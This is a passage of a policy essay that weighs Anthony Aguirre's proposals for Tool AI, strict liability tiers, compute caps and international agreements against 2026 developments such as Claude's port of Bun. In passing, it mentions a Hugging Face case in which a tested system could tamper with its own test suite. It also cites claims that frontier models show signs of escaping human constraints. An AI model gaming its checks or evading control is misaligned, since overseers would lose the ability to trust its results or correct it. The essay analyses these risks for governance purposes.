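The first item responds directly to Greenberg's objection, although Aguirre had already outlined the idea to him. It also qualifies the last item, because companies wouldn't need an extra incentive to build tools that could already compete with autonomous agents. Tool AI can't compete in the way the argument requires until the law makes agents more expensive.

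Aguirre has since moved on to another topic. The Future of Life Institute episode *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, released on 2 December 2026, is about rights for AI, judging by its title.

### A hard case: the port of Bun

A software project from a year after the Clearer Thinking interview is a useful test of what still counts as a tool, though the test is not Aguirre's. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from one programming language to another in 11 days while one engineer supervised. The original had about 535,000 lines of code.

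That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. To read all of the original code and none of the new, the engineer would have had to get through about 80 lines a minute for ten hours a day, which is too fast for anyone to check a program line by line.

Aguirre's comments to Greenberg about agents suggest that this was no longer a tool. He said a language model is a tool because it only produces text, the user decides what to do with it, and the model comes back for instructions often enough for the user to correct it. Autonomous systems could work too fast for the user to correct them, or fifty could work at once. He added that models already ran much faster than people but mostly turned out "enormous blobs of text that nobody reads". Autonomy would make that speed productive. The Bun port looks very much like what he had in mind.

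The answer is different under his definition of control. The engineer could limit the work to a copy of the code, redirect it, stop it and discard the result. Only the engineer's understanding was limited, and a port makes up for some of that. The old program shows how the new one should behave, so an engineer can run the same tests on both and examine any differences in the results.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) helps explain the conflict, because it treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. The same model can be a tool in a chat window and an agent in a company's computer system, depending on what its user lets it do and how often it has to report. On this view, "tool AI" describes a way of using a model as much as a kind of model.

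On balance, the port counts as a use of AI as a tool, because the engineer could check the outcome and undo it. Greenberg's overnight money-maker does not, because its owner can't easily tell whether its actions were acceptable and can't take back an email or a payment. The requirement to check results is hard to meet, however. The Hugging Face case suggests that a test suite is of little use if the system being tested can tamper with it.

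If Aguirre accepts the Bun port as a tool, he can't also require a person to follow every step. If he rejects it, Tool AI excludes some of the most valuable work AI now does, and the companies that profit from it will have another reason to oppose him.

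## Compute caps, liability and international agreement

On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg asked what the right regulation would be, and Aguirre proposed a combination, with safety standards first. Companies, governments and nonprofits would write the standards together, and they would be stricter for more powerful systems. A company that fell short of them and caused harm would be liable and have to pay. The compute cap came last, for people who would still try to build superintelligence because they expect to control it and become rich and powerful. He called it "a pretty blunt instrument", most useful as a backstop.

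The essay gives a different timetable. In *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre notes that the European Union took about three and a half years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. Legislators could clarify liability much sooner, because AI developers are already liable for damage they cause. Liability therefore has to work while governments set up agencies and write standards. Aguirre doesn't expect it to be enough, and writes that it is ultimately "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks to the public.

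### Liability for four systems

Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under this rule, a company pays for an injury even if it was careful, whereas normally the person suing has to show that the company was at fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for the product would be liable and they would have to settle the shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

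A developer could return to ordinary liability through a safe harbor by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, small in compute or reliably controllable. The appendices to *Keep the Future Human* add requirements that increase with the number of properties a system has in strong form. Several of these requirements involve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low.

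| System | Strong properties | Liability | Government requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | None, or intelligence if it matches experts | Ordinary | None, or possibly a safety case before release |
| Self-driving car | Autonomy, arguably intelligence | Ordinary, plus existing vehicle rules | Possibly a safety case before release |
| Controllable general assistant | Generality and intelligence | Ordinary, if the developer shows that it is passive or controllable | Registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits |
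| AGI | All three | Strict, joint and several | Approval before training, then a much stricter safety case, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |

Aguirre told Greenberg that a totally narrow image classifier should face "no regulation at all". The appendices are slightly stricter. Under them, a classifier that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist counts as strongly intelligent, so an authority could ask for a safety case before hospitals use it.

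Aguirre wants to keep the current rules for cars and add no strict liability. But under his definitions, a system is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, so a car that drives as well as a professional has two strong properties and would need registration and independent audits. It would still avoid strict liability because it can only drive.

The general assistant is the hardest case. A limited one could qualify as weak. A highly capable one has to be passive, meaning it can do very little without direct human involvement "even under modest modification". Most current language models would probably fail this test, because autonomy is easy to add. The developer could instead try to show that the assistant is controllable, but that requires a proof of safety or an analysis showing negligible expected harm. Few good assistants will qualify if regulators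 apply these tests strictly, but applying them loosely would also admit many of the agents that worry Aguirre.

Aguirre would treat building and running AGI as "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that already covers explosives. He hopes companies would then not build it until they could make it safe, and he would let judges halt work that endangers the public. He told Greenberg that the sums companies pay must be more than a tiny fraction of their revenue. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one adds no financial deterrent. Criminal penalties add some deterrence, though not for an executive who sincerely believes the system is safe.

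### The cap and its figures

The essay proposes capping the total compute behind an AI system's output, including training, at 10^27 operations, and the compute used to run the system at 10^20 operations per second. Regulators could adjust both figures. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 operations or 10^18 operations per second. Systems above either cap would be illegal, and AGI below both caps would need a license. Aguirre therefore aims the outright ban at superintelligence and relies on liability and licensing to keep companies from building AGI.

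Aguirre didn't give Greenberg any of these figures, even when Greenberg asked whether he wanted a strict cap. TWiT's summary of *Intelligent Machines* doesn't include them either. The chapter lists for the Future of Life Institute episodes don't show whether he mentioned them there.

Aguirre equates 10^18 operations per second with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. About 100,000 of these chips would therefore reach the speed limit, and at that speed they would use up the total allowance in about four months.

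If a company trains an enormous model and uses its answers to train a small one (a process called distillation), Aguirre would count the compute used for both. The essay's accounting rules include this to keep companies from reporting only the small model's compute.

Aguirre told Greenberg that a cap is "crisp and straightforward" because inspectors can measure and audit compute, and countries can agree on a number without arguing over definitions. The supply chain also helps because, according to the essay, one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips.

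The chips themselves could enforce limits. Each one can hold a secret key for signing messages, and a regulator could estimate a chip's location by timing its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometers away. A regulator could also license a fixed number of operations at a time and stop a model by refusing to renew the license.

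### Whether the cap would still work

Reasoning models challenge a limit on training compute because they use extra compute while answering. Gus Docker raised this issue in the first Future of Life Institute interview, in a ten-minute chapter titled "Do reasoning models undermine compute governance?" The written record doesn't include Aguirre's reply.

The essay counts the compute a model uses while reasoning toward the total, and the speed limit applies too, but both limits are generous. At the 10^16 operations per second that Aguirre assumes for a model like GPT-4 working at human speed, 10^27 operations would be enough for about 3,000 years of thinking about one question. The speed limit would allow 100 copies to run together at 100 times human speed. In speed and number of copies, that is uncomfortably close to his minimum for superintelligence, although larger models would need more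 compute per copy.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem. Aguirre expected them to save compute, but told Greenberg that he found it hard to imagine arbitrarily powerful AI without much more compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly the savings accumulate. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much extra compute increases capability, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods.

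By their central estimate, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. The range is wide, from no reduction to fiftyfold, mainly because the results differed across the three families. A footnote in Keep the Future Human gives a lower figure, 2.5-fold a year, from research on image recognition. Aguirre concedes there that a compute limit would not stay useful for very long if the most capable systems improved at that rate.

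| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed in December 2026 for what took 10^27 operations in March 2025 | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (the essay's footnote) | About 2 × 10^26 | About 30 months |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | About 4 × 10^25 | About 15 months |

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released figures directly relevant to the cap. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for limits based on how well models predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification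 cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Those models used less than a tenth of what Aguirre's cap allows, so the cap would not have affected their training. This is a bigger problem for his liability scheme. Keep the Future Human includes a safe harbor for models at least ten times below the caps, a threshold that could be as high as 10^26 operations. To claim it, a developer only has to supply credible estimates of training compute and running speed. With the threshold that high, some of the most capable models of 2026 could escape strict liability however autonomous, general and intelligent they were. Aguirre's accounting might put a few of them above the threshold, because it includes compute from other models that generated training data, but lowering the threshold would be a more reliable fix.

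Since June, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold for regulation, 10^25 FLOPs. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Aguirre's essay would also make developers report their models at 10^25, so this part of his plan has held up better than the cap.

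The Claude figures don't show that anyone can build superintelligence with less than 10^27 operations. Aguirre writes that a compute cap is unlikely to stop AGI unless it is quite low, and his plan lets an international agency lower it. But at Ho and colleagues' central rate, the agency would have to cut the cap tenfold about every 15 months to keep it equally strict. Each cut would extend the cap to smaller clusters and more owners, some of whom would object.

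Compute still matters to the companies. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of a company's compute can go into experiments and serving customers, and Aguirre's count leaves out discarded trial models. A company could therefore stay under the cap while using a huge amount of compute to find out how to train the next model with less.

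In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their compute and shift it away from research on new capabilities. In their example, the share going to such research falls from 66 to 20 percent. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat, but only with measures beyond their basic method. Their approach covers research that a cap misses, but auditors would have to judge what each job is for, so it would lose much of the simplicity that attracts Aguirre to compute limits.

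A cap can still stop companies from reaching superintelligence through scale alone, and Aguirre told Greenberg that compute was the way to do this "at least in the short term". By December 2026, a cap of 10^27 was too high to do much else.

### China and the nuclear comparisons

Greenberg asked how much safer the world would be if the United States adopted these measures and China didn't. Aguirre said that each government first has to conclude, for selfish reasons, that it could not control such a system. Each would then stop its own companies, and the two would agree to stop everyone else. If only one of them believes it, he said, "that's a problem".

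Keep the Future Human describes a possible sequence of steps. The United States asks companies to stop training runs above the cap, and warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't do the same. Within about a year, it registers large training runs and requires controls on AI hardware. It then negotiates with China and other countries that make advanced chips to create an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would get technical support, and export controls would keep high-end hardware from countries that stay out.

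Aguirre compared compute to uranium, a scarce resource that governments can restrict. Chips are easier to restrict in one way, because manufacturers can build locks into them. But unlike the uranium needed for a bomb, the compute needed for a given level of AI capability may well fall severalfold every year.

He also cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Once the United States and the Soviet Union backed it, many countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for other benefits, but those two kept their own. The treaty is a good precedent for the United States and China jointly restraining other countries, but a poor one for the two restraining themselves, which Aguirre's plan requires first.

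On *Intelligent Machines*, according to TWiT, Leo Laporte brought up the Manhattan Project, whose scientists built the atomic bomb for fear that Nazi Germany would get it first. Aguirre answered that there are no Nazis about to build a world-destroying AI, and that "we could easily not build these things". This is a fair point about the danger, but it may not persuade a government that sees China as a rival it must beat.

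Aguirre took some hope from humanity's survival in the 80 years since the bomb, despite the predictions of brilliant scientists. The comparison offers limited comfort because governments did build the weapons. It shows that people can live with a dangerous technology for decades, but not that they can refrain from creating one.

As of November 2026, neither government had made the decision Aguirre's plan requires. President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...*. The United States was, however, restricting China's access to compute. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a new licensing rule for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to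 Chinese companies.

Official language in China came closer to Aguirre's. Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. China's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. These statements are signs of concern about control, but safety standards fall far short of an agreement to stop.

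### Whether AGI is inevitable

Greenberg asked why society doesn't just decline to build something so dangerous. Aguirre found this strange too, since he thought not building AGI and superintelligence would deal with all the dangers he had listed. He blamed the race for power and money, along with a sincere belief that more intelligence will bring more of the benefits technology has already brought. He respected that belief but had much less patience with the idea that people always develop a powerful technology once they can.

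His first counterexample was human germline engineering, which changes genes that children inherit. "We just haven't done it," he said. In fact, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. The case still partly supports Aguirre, because a Chinese court later sent the scientist to prison and the practice did not spread. But engineered children would take decades to give a country any advantage, whereas a new AI model can bring in money within weeks.

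Eugenics, his other example, has the same long delay. It is also a precedent for stopping after great harm, since several countries, including the United States, sterilized people by force before the practice became taboo. Aguirre said that people partly fought a world war over eugenics. In a footnote to Keep the Future Human, he writes that the wish to stop AGI will probably spread either through intense public education or after a significant disaster, and he hopes it will be through education.

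The executive summary of Keep the Future Human also cites limits on space weapons and environmentally destructive processes. Such cases refute the claim that people never turn down a powerful technology, but they give less reason to expect restraint when rivals see a large, quick reward.

Others say that a ban would only leave AGI to people who ignore it. Aguirre called it "preposterous" that someone could secretly train such a system in a basement. The transcript garbles the hardware he listed, but he apparently meant about 100,000 H100 chips drawing a gigawatt of power for a month. He is right that this couldn't be done in a basement, but by the essay's conversion, a run of 10^26 operations needs only about 10,000 of those chips for four months. A government could hide a cluster that size much more easily, especially on a military site.

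A commenter on backslashN's post similarly concluded from the Claude figures that covert projects are easier than planners had assumed, and that a pause therefore can't last as long. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that even with the latest methods, a model like Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 operations. If he is right, inspectors could still look for large clusters, but only until methods improve again.

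### Open-source models

In the closing round of quick questions, Greenberg asked about models that companies publish for anyone to use, as Meta has done. Aguirre thought this had "basically been fine for the most part". He said publishing true AGI would be "quite disastrous" and worried that developers would pass the point where release becomes dangerous before anyone noticed.

A regulator can't recall a published model once people have copied it. Thousands of users could each remove the safeguards from their copy and run it on hardware too small for the speed limit to cover. The essay therefore doesn't exempt open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, from safety requirements. Aguirre wants assessors to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. It would also be hard for an open-weight model to qualify as passive, because anyone could modify it to act on its own.

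This makes approval before release more important than liability afterwards. But Aguirre himself says nobody knows where the threshold is, so regulators would sometimes have to refuse a release that would have been harmless.
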